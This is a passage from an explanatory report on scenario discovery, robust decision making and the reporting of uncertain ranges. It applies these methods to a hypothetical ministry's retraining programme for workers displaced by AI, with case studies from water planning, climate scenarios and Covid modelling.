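Two tests then check the four conditions. The first repeats the search on ten resamples of the data. It found three of the conditions every time and the fourth, on the cost of making fuel from plant fibre, nine times. The second test estimates the probability that chance could have produced each condition's effect, which is tiny for the first three but 16% for the fourth. The tests give different results for the fourth condition, and the guide drops it. The box then covers 76% of the expensive runs, and 72% of the runs inside it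 are expensive, so the simpler description loses little.

The requirement is most likely to be expensive when plant material for fuel is scarce, its substitute is costly, and consumers barely cut their energy use when prices rise. The last condition depends on a behavioural parameter, the price elasticity of demand. The three conditions do not cover the other 21 expensive runs. The best second box that PRIM found for those runs scored 0.35, below the required minimum of 0.8.

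CART gives a more complicated result on the same data, dividing the runs into eight regions. The best region covers 61% of the expensive runs with a density of 64%. Adding the second-best region raises coverage to 83% but lowers density to 57%.

Different conditions sometimes lead to the same outcome. In *Scenario discovery analysis of drivers of solar and wind energy transitions*, Woodard and Morris (2023) assigned high or low values to 12 inputs of GCAM, the model that other researchers used for AI's electricity demand. Across more than 4,000 runs, they found four combinations that led to high shares of wind and solar power. Reporting only one would mislead readers about what the result requires.

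*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a RAND summary, describes how a water agency in southern California tested its long-term plan in 200 futures. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost was at least 20% above the best estimate, which happened in about 120 futures. Three of the six uncertain inputs explained the high costs, but only in combination: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. Testing the inputs one at a time could easily have missed this combination.

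The second example depends on an assumption about behaviour. In 2007, the US Congress debated and then renewed a law under which the government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. During the debate, RAND ran a model on thousands of combinations of 17 inputs to find out when the law would save taxpayers money. Two inputs mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses a future Congress would pay. The law saved money over a wide range of both. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded it would cost money because they assumed Congress would pay uninsured victims nothing. Almost any other assumption would have reversed their answer.

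### No published application to AI policy

Analysts have used scenario discovery for health systems, tourism and logistics, and *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) uses it to study how greener cities affect stress. By early December 2026, however, no one appeared to have published a study applying it to an AI policy. There were only proposals to build suitable models for organisations that work on AI governance.

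Some existing work comes close to this method. Tadepalli completed most of the steps by running a model 200,000 times and labelling each run by whether AI progress kept accelerating, but did not search for a box (a set of input ranges that predicts the outcome) or test a policy. Korinek and colleagues ran their model on thousands of survey respondents' answers, but also did not test a policy.

A likely reason for the lack of applications is that scenario discovery needs a specific policy and a threshold for failure, and few governments have stated either for AI. The ministry's 5% limit is invented, and real programmes rarely publish the number of people they could handle. Computing is probably not much of an obstacle, because Korinek and colleagues' equations can be solved in a fraction of a second.

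### Four ways to get a misleading box

The box PRIM finds depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, just as widening the range for new tasks earlier changed which input mattered most for displacement. Suppose the ministry again replaces the most favourable reinstatement ratio of 0.50 with 0.95. The programme now fails in 36 cases, all with a ratio of 0.25 or lower. That condition has a coverage of 100% and a density of 67%, compared with 86% and 57% for diffusion of 40% or more, so PRIM would restrict the reinstatement ratio first.

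The remedy is to set each range as wide as the evidence allows, publish the ranges with the box, and repeat the search with other defensible ranges. Diffusion of 40% or more covers over 85% of the failures with either range, so it is a fairly safe warning sign even though it does not always come first. The analyst should also check whether an edge of the box is just the end of the sampled range. In the energy example, the box runs down to the smallest supply of plant material the modellers tried, and nothing suggests that an even smaller supply would be safe.

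The 81 cases treat the inputs as independent, so they may include futures that make no sense, and failures in those futures also affect where the box is drawn. Analysts can screen them out with cross-impact balance analysis, in which experts score how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. A future is consistent if every factor is in the state that gets the highest total score from the states of the other factors in that future.

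Suppose experts give very capable AI a score of +2 for fast adoption and −2 for slow adoption. On those scores alone, capable AI with slow adoption would be inconsistent. But if strict rules on office software score −3 for fast adoption and +3 for slow, the totals become −1 and +1, and slow adoption is the consistent outcome. Experts using this method therefore have to explain why an odd combination might happen.

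Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used this method to build futures for Germany's energy transition from 15 factors with three states each, which gives about 14 million combinations. One language model played all five experts and supplied the scores. This takes little effort, but in Murray and colleagues' study of cyberattacks, simulated experts agreed with one another more than real experts did. A ministry should therefore have people check the scores.

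Screening can also remove futures that later happen. Factory owners' slow switch to electric motors, for example, might once have looked inconsistent. It is safest to report the box with and without the screened cases. If the ministry drops the 18 cases that pair the lowest affected share with the highest diffusion, or the reverse, 35 failures remain among 63 cases. The diffusion condition then has 97% coverage and 76% density, so in this example the box hardly depends on those cases.

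A box of failure conditions gives little warning if nobody can observe whether those conditions hold. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, its spread and its productivity gains are growing, though other economic shocks could blur the early signs. Capabilities and spread correspond to two inputs in the formula for lost tasks, the affected share and diffusion. Productivity gains are not in the formula, and Korinek's list leaves out the other two inputs, automation and new tasks. New tasks are particularly hard to count because official lists of occupations take years to catch up.

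The ministry can often replace a condition with one that is easier to measure. The affected share, the automation share and the reinstatement ratio are equally good second conditions after the cut on diffusion, because each leaves 36 cases, of which 31 are failures. The easiest to measure might be the automation share, for which AI companies already have usage logs.

An analyst can also combine two inputs into one with a clear meaning. For example, multiplying the affected share by diffusion gives the share of all work that people do with AI. Requiring this share to be at least 12% gives a coverage and a density of 82%, a better balance than any row in the peeling table. Combining inputs also helps when the boundary between success and failure is a curve, which a box can follow only in steps. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that makes slanted cuts and found that it did no better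 than PRIM or CART. A slanted cut through several inputs is also hard to explain to a minister.

Surveys of work hours come close to measuring this combined input, but their results are about four times the model's figure for mid-2026. The ministry must therefore convert one scale to the other before comparing a survey result with the 12%.

**Someone chooses the threshold after seeing the results.** The definition of failure strongly affects the box, as the diffusion condition shows.

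| The programme fails if labour loses more than | Failures among 81 cases | Coverage of "diffusion at least 40%" | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of tasks | 56 | 84% | 87% |
| 5% | 45 | 89% | 74% |
| 7% | 32 | 94% | 56% |
| 10% | 18 | 100% | 33% |

An official could make diffusion look decisive by setting the failure threshold at 4% and reporting that the programme fails in nearly nine out of ten cases with high diffusion, or play down the danger by setting it at 10% and reporting that it fails in one in three. If failure is instead defined relatively, as "the worst tenth of the runs", a tenth of the runs will fail however good the policy is.

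The ministry should write down the threshold and the reason for it before anyone runs the model. The best reason is a physical or legal limit, such as the number of trainers it can hire by 2030 or the sum parliament has approved. It should also publish the results for thresholds on either side, since its estimate of its own capacity could be wrong too.

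## Choosing policies that hold up across the range

A ministry that knows under what conditions its retraining programme would fail can enlarge the programme, make it easier to expand later, or accept the risk. Robust decision making is a method for comparing such choices without first agreeing on a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in a 2003 RAND book. A robust policy does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is not the best policy in any of them.

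### How the method works

Robust decision making grew out of arguments about military simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged their combat-modelling colleagues to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what use that insight was. In robust decision making, a model too crude to predict a war or an economy is still useful because it can show which plans go wrong under which assumptions.

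The people who will make the decision and those it will affect start by agreeing on goals, listing the options and the uncertain inputs, and choosing a model that links them. Analysts then run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures and use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which each one fails. Next, they change the options, or invent new ones, to deal with the failures. Finally, they set out how much protection each option gives and what must be given up to get it, and the decision-makers choose. Groups often repeat some of these steps, because people revise their goals once they see how the options fail.

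In conventional planning, experts first agree on a forecast, and officials then pick the best policy for it. But Lempert and colleagues note that officials may argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or agree on a forecast and choose a policy that fails when events turn out differently. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on predictions can undermine trust.

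Analysts who use the method can still use probabilities, usually at the end, to work out how likely a future would have to be for someone to prefer one option to another.

### Regret and the size of the programme

Suppose the ministry must decide how large to make its programme. In the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, labour loses 1%, 6.75% and 27% of its tasks, and each percentage point is the work of 100,000 people. For simplicity, everyone whose work AI takes over needs a place, although in reality many would move to other tasks without one. As before, a place costs $10,000 whether or not anyone uses it, so capacity for one point costs $1 billion. Each point of unmet need costs the country $3 billion in lost earnings and benefits.

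The ministry considers programmes of 2, 7 and 27 points. If it builds 2 points and the need turns out to be 6.75, it pays $2 billion for the programme and $14.25 billion for the unmet 4.75 points, or $16.25 billion in total. The 7-point programme would have cost only $7 billion. The difference, $9.25 billion, is the regret of the 2-point programme in that scenario:

regret = cost of the chosen option in a future − cost of the cheapest listed option in that future

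The programme in the last row of the table starts at 2 points and expands only when needed. Late expansion costs $1.5 billion a point because the ministry has to hire trainers and rent buildings in a hurry.

| Programme | Cost if need is 1 (regret) | Cost if need is 6.75 (regret) | Cost if need is 27 (regret) | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 (0) | 16.25 (9.25) | 77 (50) | 50 |
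| 7 points | 7 (5) | 7 (0) | 67 (40) | 40 |
| 27 points | 27 (25) | 27 (20) | 27 (0) | 25 |
| 2 points, expanding | 2 (0) | 9.1 (2.1) | 39.5 (12.5) | 12.5 |

*All figures in billions of dollars.*

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose worst regret is smallest, a rule now called minimax regret. Among the three fixed programmes, the rule selects the largest, which wastes $25 billion in the scenario that both of the ministry's officials think most likely. The expanding programme's worst regret is half that of the largest fixed programme.

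That advantage depends on how much late expansion costs. If each late point costs *c* billion dollars, the expanding programme's regret in the extreme scenario is 25 × (*c* − 1) billion dollars, which is below the largest programme's $25 billion only if *c* is less than 2.

Analysts can also use the table to design better options. Starting an expanding programme at about 10 points instead of 7 lowers its worst regret from $10 billion to about $8.5 billion. Beyond that, the worst regret rises again because the ministry spends more on capacity it may not need.

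### Why measures of robustness disagree

Minimax regret is one of many ways to measure robustness. A more pessimistic rule, from the statistician Abraham Wald, compares options only by their worst outcomes. Economists traditionally fall back on averaging over all futures with equal weights. Many robust decision making studies use the domain criterion, which counts the futures in which an option meets a set goal. In the table below, the goal is a limit on total cost.

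| Measure | 2 points | 7 points | 27 points | 2 points, expanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cost, $ billion | 77 | 67 | **27** | 39.5 |
| Worst regret, $ billion | 50 | 40 | 25 | **12.5** |
| Average cost, equal weights, $ billion | 31.8 | 27 | 27 | **16.9** |
| Scenarios costing $10 billion or less | 1 of 3 | **2 of 3** | 0 of 3 | **2 of 3** |
| Scenarios costing $30 billion or less | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 2 of 3 |

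The largest programme has the lowest worst-case cost because only the extreme scenario matters on that measure. It does badly on regret because regret also includes money spent on unfilled places. On the domain criterion, it moves from last to first when the limit rises from $10 billion to $30 billion.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain why robustness measures can rank the same options differently by splitting each measure into three steps. The analyst first decides what to record for each future, such as cost, regret, or whether the option met its goal. The analyst then chooses which futures to count, perhaps all of them or only the worst. The last step combines the results into one number. Two measures tend to rank options alike if they share these steps, or if the same options do well in most futures.

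McPhail and colleagues applied a range of robustness measures to three water problems and counted how often two measures ranked a pair of options in the same order. For 72 plans to extend the water supply of Adelaide, Australia, worst outcome and worst regret agreed on only 46% of pairs, about what chance would give. Worst regret agreed on 92% of pairs with a rule that looks only at each plan's best outcome. For an Italian lake and a hypothetical Dutch river, worst outcome and worst regret agreed on 89 to 98% of pairs. An analyst who finds that the choice of measure matters little in one study therefore cannot assume the same of the next.

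They advise matching the measure to the problem. A count of futures suits a hard limit, such as a city that must not run out of water. Regret suits planners who also worry about building too much. The ministry shares that worry, so regret is a sensible main measure, with a count of futures added if parliament has fixed the budget.

Different measures of robustness sometimes favour the same policy. David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner energy technology, both together, and neither. In their model, firms learn about a new technology partly from other firms that have adopted it. They tested the four policies in 1,611 futures, all of which reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but differed up to tenfold in emissions by mid-century. Combining the tax and the subsidy was the robust choice by both the domain criterion and minimax regret.

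### Adding the officials' probabilities

The first official gave the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios chances of 80%, 18% and 2%, and the colleague gave them 60%, 30% and 10%. Weighting the costs by each set of chances gives an expected cost.

| Programme | Expected cost, first official | Expected cost, colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 7 points | 8.2 | 13.0 |
| 27 points | 27.0 | 27.0 |
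| 2 points, expanding | 4.0 | 7.9 |

*Billions of dollars.*

If the ministry could build only a fixed programme, the first official would choose 2 points and the colleague 7. Capacity costs a third as much as unmet need, so the larger programme becomes the better choice when the chance that need exceeds the modest scenario's 1 point reaches about a third. The first official puts that chance at 20% and the colleague at 40%.

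Both officials would reject the 27-point programme, although it has the lowest worst-case regret of the three fixed programmes. It would cost less on average than the expanding programme only if the extreme scenario had a probability above about 60 to 67%, depending on how the remaining probability is divided. Both officials think that scenario is much less likely than that.

Both officials also prefer the expanding programme to every fixed one, so they can agree on a policy even though their forecasts differ. The expanding programme stays cheapest until late expansion costs more than $3 billion a point with the first official's weights, or about $2.8 billion with the colleague's. Minimax regret favours it only up to $2 billion a point.

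### Signposts, triggers and timing

The expanding programme is an adaptive plan, which consists of actions to take now, signposts, triggers and prepared responses. A signpost is a measurement to watch over time, and a trigger is the value at which the plan changes. The ministry might watch the share of suitable work that people do with AI, and order more places if it passes 20% by mid-2028.

The arithmetic above assumes that extra places are ready when workers need them. For each point that arrives too late, the ministry pays $1.5 billion and the country still bears the $3 billion cost of the unmet need. If a sixth of the capacity added later arrives too late, its average cost reaches $2 billion a point (1.5 + 3 × 1/6), and the expanding programme loses its advantage over the largest one under minimax regret.

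Whether adoption data can prevent this depends on how long expansion takes. If hiring trainers and building courses takes 18 months, the ministry has to decide by mid-2028 to be ready in 2030. On the paths worked out earlier, adoption in mid-2028 is about 15% in the modest scenario and 24% in the substantial one, so a 20% trigger can tell the scenarios apart only if the measurement is accurate to within about four points. If expansion takes two and a half years, the ministry has to decide by mid-2027, when adoption is 12% and 16% in the two scenarios, and the measurement has to be accurate to within about two points.

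Estimates of AI adoption from existing surveys differ by far more than that. The ministry can partly solve this by running one survey with fixed wording and defining the trigger as a rise in adoption since mid-2026. Even so, the data would arrive only just in time for an 18-month expansion.

Adoption is also an incomplete signpost, because at 60% diffusion labour could lose anywhere from 3% to 27% of its tasks, depending on what AI can do, how often it replaces workers and how many new tasks appear. Office workers' unemployment benefit claims are closer to what the ministry needs to know, but they rise only after people have lost their jobs. The ministry could therefore use adoption data to trigger cheap, reversible steps, such as signing standby contracts with colleges, and wait for benefit claims before paying for most of the places.

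False alarms are expensive too. If the ministry expands from 2 points to 27 and the modest scenario follows, its regret is $37.5 billion, more than the largest programme's worst case. If it expands to 7 points first and waits for a second trigger before going further, its regret from a false alarm is $7.5 billion.

### Two water plans

Water planners have tested adaptive plans more thoroughly than anyone has tested them for AI. Lempert and colleagues' most detailed case is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California, whose long-term plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. RAND's analysts kept the plan's early investments and added a rule that every five years the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a set size. The number of failures fell to about 30.

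The agency then looked at further early investments. Adopting all of them would have removed almost every failure, but they were harder to carry out. It chose the adaptive plan with more water recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years. That plan failed in 25 simulated futures. According to Lempert and colleagues, the analysis also helped win support from customers who doubted climate change, since they could see the plan's value without accepting a climate forecast. The improvement was measured only in simulations, though, so it does not show how the plan performed in practice.

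The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people, and seven US states, Native American tribes and Mexico all have claims on its water. The rules for running its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, compared five sets of new rules, as its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes. It tested each set in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It measured robustness as the share of futures in which the rules met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month.

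The agency then searched for the conditions in which each set of rules fails. One set, the Supply Driven alternative, would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten years. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. State officials who disagree about the future climate can still see that a repeat of those years would be enough to cause the failure.

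The analysis did not produce an agreement, even though the bureau held more than 100 meetings and opened an online tool in which outsiders designed 356 sets of rules. The Bureau of Reclamation's January draft plan, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), names no preferred option because the parties had not reached consensus. In June, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) reported that talks were deadlocked and that the federal government would impose a ten-year plan if the states could not agree.

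In some futures, also, no option was adequate. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) concludes that even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures. Comparing options can show that all of them are inadequate, but people still have to find a better one and persuade others to accept it.

In August, the Interior Department (2026) issued a ten-year framework that allows a broad range of operations but sets detailed rules only for 2027 and 2028. The department will write later rules within the same framework. This is a kind of adaptive plan, since the government can change the rules as the river changes.

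Evan Bloom's 2015 study of the same river shows how slowly evidence can accumulate. Bloom imagined a planner who in 2012 gives a 25% chance to a severe decline in the river's flow, a 50% chance to a milder decline and a 25% chance to neither. The planner then revises these probabilities as measurements arrive. In one simulated future with the severe decline, the planner has ruled out "neither" by 2040 but is still not certain which decline is happening. Evidence about AI adoption should accumulate much faster, but the ministry would have at most two years of data, from mid-2026 to mid-2028, before it had to decide.

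### Proposals for AI policy

Work on AI policy in 2025 and 2026 has used the terms of robust decision making more than its calculations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers recommend actions that are useful whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring government staff who can evaluate AI systems. They would tie support for workers to observed job losses and wages, but they warn that the programmes must already be in place, because unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that move with the worker take years to legislate and set up. They also say that annual assessments will be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s.

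The same researchers want governments to set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They advise against responses that start automatically, because AI has already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy. For the ministry, that experience is arguably a reason to make some responses automatic. If officials tend to let milestones pass, a response agreed and funded in advance is more likely to happen than one that depends on a fresh decision. Automatic responses make most sense for cheap steps, with a review before expensive ones.

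Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, reviewed four prominent AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All of them can be amended or replaced, but none specifies the information that would prompt a change. For instance, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems. Kolt and colleagues see this as only partly a fault, since detailed rules cannot anticipate every situation. But they also argue that governments must be able to act early, because by the time they understand a harm properly it may have spread too far to stop.

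AI companies have gone further than governments in setting triggers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that each trigger covers only one company and one type of hazard, so nobody knows how the others would respond in a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file if-then plans and list the resources they have set aside. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and regulators could reward good plans or penalise firms that fail to act on them.

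Mengesha also explains why organisations resist such commitments. False alarms damage their credibility, missed signals let harm build up, and a published trigger limits what managers can do later. Indicators also become outdated unless someone funds their continued collection. The ministry's adoption survey would face this risk if a later government cut its budget before 2028.

None of these three works runs policy options through a model. To do so, a ministry would first have to find the real costs of capacity, unmet need and late expansion, because the example above uses invented figures.

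### Hidden weights, worst cases and the cost of insurance

Critics argue that robust decision making still relies on probabilities but hides them, because counting successes, like counting failures in scenario discovery, gives every chosen future equal weight. For example, the 2-point programme covers the whole need in one of the three published scenarios (33%) and in 7 of the 81 combinations of inputs (9%), while the first official puts the probability at 80%.

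*Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020) tested different sets of futures on a standard problem about lake pollution and found that the choice of set strongly affected how robust each option appeared.

Counting the futures in which an option works is therefore safer for comparing options, as the Bureau of Reclamation does, than for stating how likely one is to work. Analysts can repeat the count with several sets of futures and see whether the ranking of the options changes. Minimax regret avoids part of the problem, because adding futures in the middle of the range usually makes no difference. Using all 81 combinations instead of the three scenarios leaves every worst regret in the ministry's table unchanged, since the lowest and highest needs are still 1 and 27 points.

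But that makes the result depend heavily on the most extreme future. If the ministry left out the extreme scenario, the best fixed programme by minimax regret would have 7 points instead of 27. The outcome therefore depends largely on who decides whether a 27-point loss is plausible.

The minimax regret choice also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds an insurance contract with foreign lenders that costs the ministry $40 billion in the modest and substantial scenarios but only $14 billion in the extreme one, when it pays out. Its worst regret is $38 billion, so nobody would choose it. But adding it raises the expanding programme's regret in the extreme scenario from $12.5 billion to $25.5 billion, because the cheapest option there now costs $14 billion. The largest programme's worst regret stays at $25 billion, so minimax regret now favours it, although neither programme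 has changed.

Analysts can partly address the weaknesses of minimax regret. When there are many futures, they can use the 90th percentile of regret instead of the maximum, which reduces the influence of any single future. They can also fix the list of policies before running the model and include only those the government could adopt. The most useful check is to publish the whole table of costs, because a policy's costs, unlike its regrets, do not depend on which other policies are on the list. Minimax regret is good for spotting policies with a serious weakness, but it should not by itself determine which policy to choose.

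A more practical objection is that robust plans cost money that a government may never need to spend. The table includes no charge for keeping the ability to expand, but colleges will want payment for holding space and trainers ready. If this standby fee is $3 billion, the first official's expected cost for the expanding programme rises to $7.0 billion, more than the $6.1 billion for a fixed 2-point programme. The colleague would still prefer to expand, at $10.9 billion against $13.0 billion. Under minimax regret, the expanding programme would beat the largest one until the fee reached $12.5 billion.

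The RAND researchers also argue that, in AI policy generally, any extra precaution can be defended by mentioning a possible catastrophe, while the harms of too much precaution, such as research that nobody does, are spread out and hard to see. A standby fee is easier to assess because the ministry can ask colleges for quotes and compare them with the break-even values, about $2 billion for the first official and $5 billion for the colleague.

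## Reporting ranges so that policymakers do not misread them

A minister deciding whether to pay colleges a standby fee will probably read one page about the ministry's model, or a newspaper's account of that page. Readers of published ranges tend to make the same few mistakes. They take the highest scenario for the expected one, or the share of jobs AI could affect for the share it will destroy. They treat a conditional result as a forecast, settle on the middle of the range, or ignore the model because the range is wide. In the best-known cases, the original document included a warning against the mistake, so a disclaimer alone does not prevent it.

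### A worst case that became "business as usual"

Climate researchers created RCP8.5 in 2011 as one of four greenhouse-gas pathways for testing climate models. The number refers to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface in 2100. Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* describes it as a "very high baseline" scenario, with warming of nearly 5 °C by 2100. In climate modelling, a baseline is a future without new climate policy, and RCP8.5 was near the top of the range of these futures. But many later studies and news reports called it "business as usual", which most people take to mean what will happen if nothing changes.

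In *Emissions*, a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They pointed out that the worst case, RCP8.5, required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which would take more coal than some estimates of what can be profitably mined. Policies at the time pointed to about 3 °C of warming.

Other researchers defended the scenario. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) found that the scenario's total emissions had matched the historical record to within 1%, and that it was still the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. That is a good reason to use RCP8.5 to study physical risks over the next few decades, but it is little evidence about coal use in 2080. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but did not think the change very substantive.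 Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper op-ed had already used an earlier version of Hausfather's argument to dismiss the need for rapid emission cuts.

Both the misreading and its correction had political consequences. In May 2025 a White House executive order listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. A year later, the researchers who design scenarios for the next IPCC reports left out emissions that high. They said cheaper renewable energy and other trends had made them implausible, as quoted by Hausfather, Peters and Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5*. President Trump then posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong, and several news outlets repeated the claim. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026), which Hausfather co-wrote, points out that the IPCC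 does not develop or own scenarios and had published no such admission.

The world is still on course for 2.5 to 3 °C of warming, according to one of the scientists Carbon Brief interviewed. *New Global Climate Scenarios*, a statement from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, says warming under the new high scenario could still exceed 4 °C by 2100. A scenario can become implausible, but it can be wrong only if someone offered it as a forecast. Scientists and journalists who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" had done roughly that, which made it easy to believe the accusation that the scenario was wrong.

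### Exposure reported as job loss

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and on nine job characteristics, such as manual dexterity and persuasion, and used it to score 702 occupations. Occupations that scored above 0.7 counted as high risk. Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do these jobs within a decade or two, but wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate.

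Many people read Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast of job losses. In 2015 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, cited an estimate from a similar method that up to 15 million British jobs were at risk, and newspapers reported that robots threatened 15 million jobs. A year later, Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks people do in individual jobs, instead of scoring whole occupations, and found that only 9% of US jobs were highly automatable. US employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013, which refutes the popular reading but not Frey and Osborne's estimate, because they never said when employers would use the technology.

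The ministry's three scenarios show how far apart exposure and actual losses can be.

| Scenario | Share of tasks AI can affect | Share of tasks labour loses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| Substantial | 30% | 6.75% | 4.4 |
| Extreme | 50% | 27% | 1.9 |

Measures of exposure to AI are most misleading about job losses when people use AI little and mostly as an assistant. That is also when a false alarm about jobs wastes the most retraining money.

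Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* made a version of the same mistake in September 2026. It reported that AI performs half of all knowledge work by 2030 in the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, but in that scenario AI is *able* to do half. Korinek and colleagues assume that people use AI on 40% of the occasions when it could help, so it affects only about a fifth of cognitive workers' tasks. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* explained the difference correctly in two sentences.

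### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021 several teams of scientists modelled the spread of Omicron, a new variant of Covid, for the British government. A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published scenarios in which England had roughly 25,000 to 75,000 deaths by the end of April 2022. For these figures, the team assumed that the government would add no new restrictions and that Omicron would be as severe as the earlier Delta variant. A week later, other scenarios included a peak of up to 6,000 deaths a day, which made the headlines.

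The government imposed no further restrictions in England. Omicron was milder, people voluntarily cut their contacts, and daily deaths across the UK peaked below 300. England's total for those five months was near the bottom of the London School's range, and the figure of 6,000 deaths a day was never a forecast, but some commentators concluded that the modelling had failed.

The modellers were still partly responsible for the confusion. Fraser Nelson, editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley, who chaired the government's modelling committee, why the scenarios left out a milder Omicron. Medley replied that modellers generally model what officials ask for, and that officials are mostly interested in situations that would require a decision. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios for testing whether hospitals could cope, but a poor way to show the public what might happen, because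 readers would assume that the published range included the good outcomes too.

Any assumption that all the scenarios share should be stated next to the range. All three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios assume that there is no recession, that robots do not take over physical work and that the government does not respond. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, also deliberately leaves out future government policies, so that officials can test policies against its scenarios. It describes five futures, says that they are not predictions and does not assess how likely they are. However, its foreword, which a busy reader is more likely to remember, says it is clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the first scenario, "Slow Burn", in which limited adoption brings minimal economic gains.

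### The middle of a range, and a range that seems too wide

The US agency that regulates fuel economy made both of the remaining mistakes when it valued carbon dioxide emissions. It first set the estimates aside because they varied so widely. It later used $7 a tonne, the midpoint between a figure for damage to the United States alone and one for damage worldwide, although nobody had estimated the harm at $7 by either definition.

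The middle of a range also depends on the scale. In the ministry's scenarios, labour loses between 1% and 27% of its tasks. The ordinary midpoint is 14%, or the work of 1.4 million people. On a logarithmic scale, which better suits a product of several uncertain numbers, the midpoint is 5.2%, or 520,000 people. The two officials' probabilities imply average losses of 2.6% and 5.3%, and neither official gave more than a 10% chance of losing 14% or more. A reader who took 14% as the best estimate would expect about three to five times as much displacement as the officials do.

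Peter Schwartz, a former scenario planner at Shell, warned in 1991 that readers offered three scenarios will treat the middle one as the forecast. Names such as "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" make this more likely because they rank the scenarios by size. GO-Science instead names its five scenarios after what happens in them, such as "Open Frontier" and "Transformation Economy". Careful naming offers only weak protection, though, as readers misread "RCP8.5" despite its neutral label.

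A wide range can still settle part of a decision. A programme for 1% of tasks costs $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of harm in all of the ministry's scenarios, so the ministry should build a programme at least that large. Neither official's probabilities justify building for 27% of tasks in advance. The uncertainty matters only for the programme sizes in between, and stating this in the report gives officials less reason to dismiss the model.

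### How journalists reported the Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues did not present any of their scenarios, including the extreme one, as a prediction. The coverage was mixed.

Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) took its headline from the extreme scenario, softened it with "could", and mentioned all three scenarios in the summary underneath. The Tom's Guide headline said without qualification that the economy "gets 32% richer while workers get left behind", although the article says that Anthropic is not predicting this and calls the extreme scenario a stress test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, put the range in the headline. Axios reported the results for all three scenarios, listed what the model leaves out, and quoted Peter McCrory, a co-author of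 the paper, as saying that the scenarios "are not predetermined". Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) explained that the outcome depends heavily on adoption.

No headline called the extreme scenario a forecast outright, but two of the six named here, including Open Magazine's, used results that occur only in that scenario. None of the six gave the condition for those results. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the company's public page about the model, says that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI and quick adoption by firms. A headline could have included the first of these, for example "If AI learns to improve itself, growth could reach 15%".

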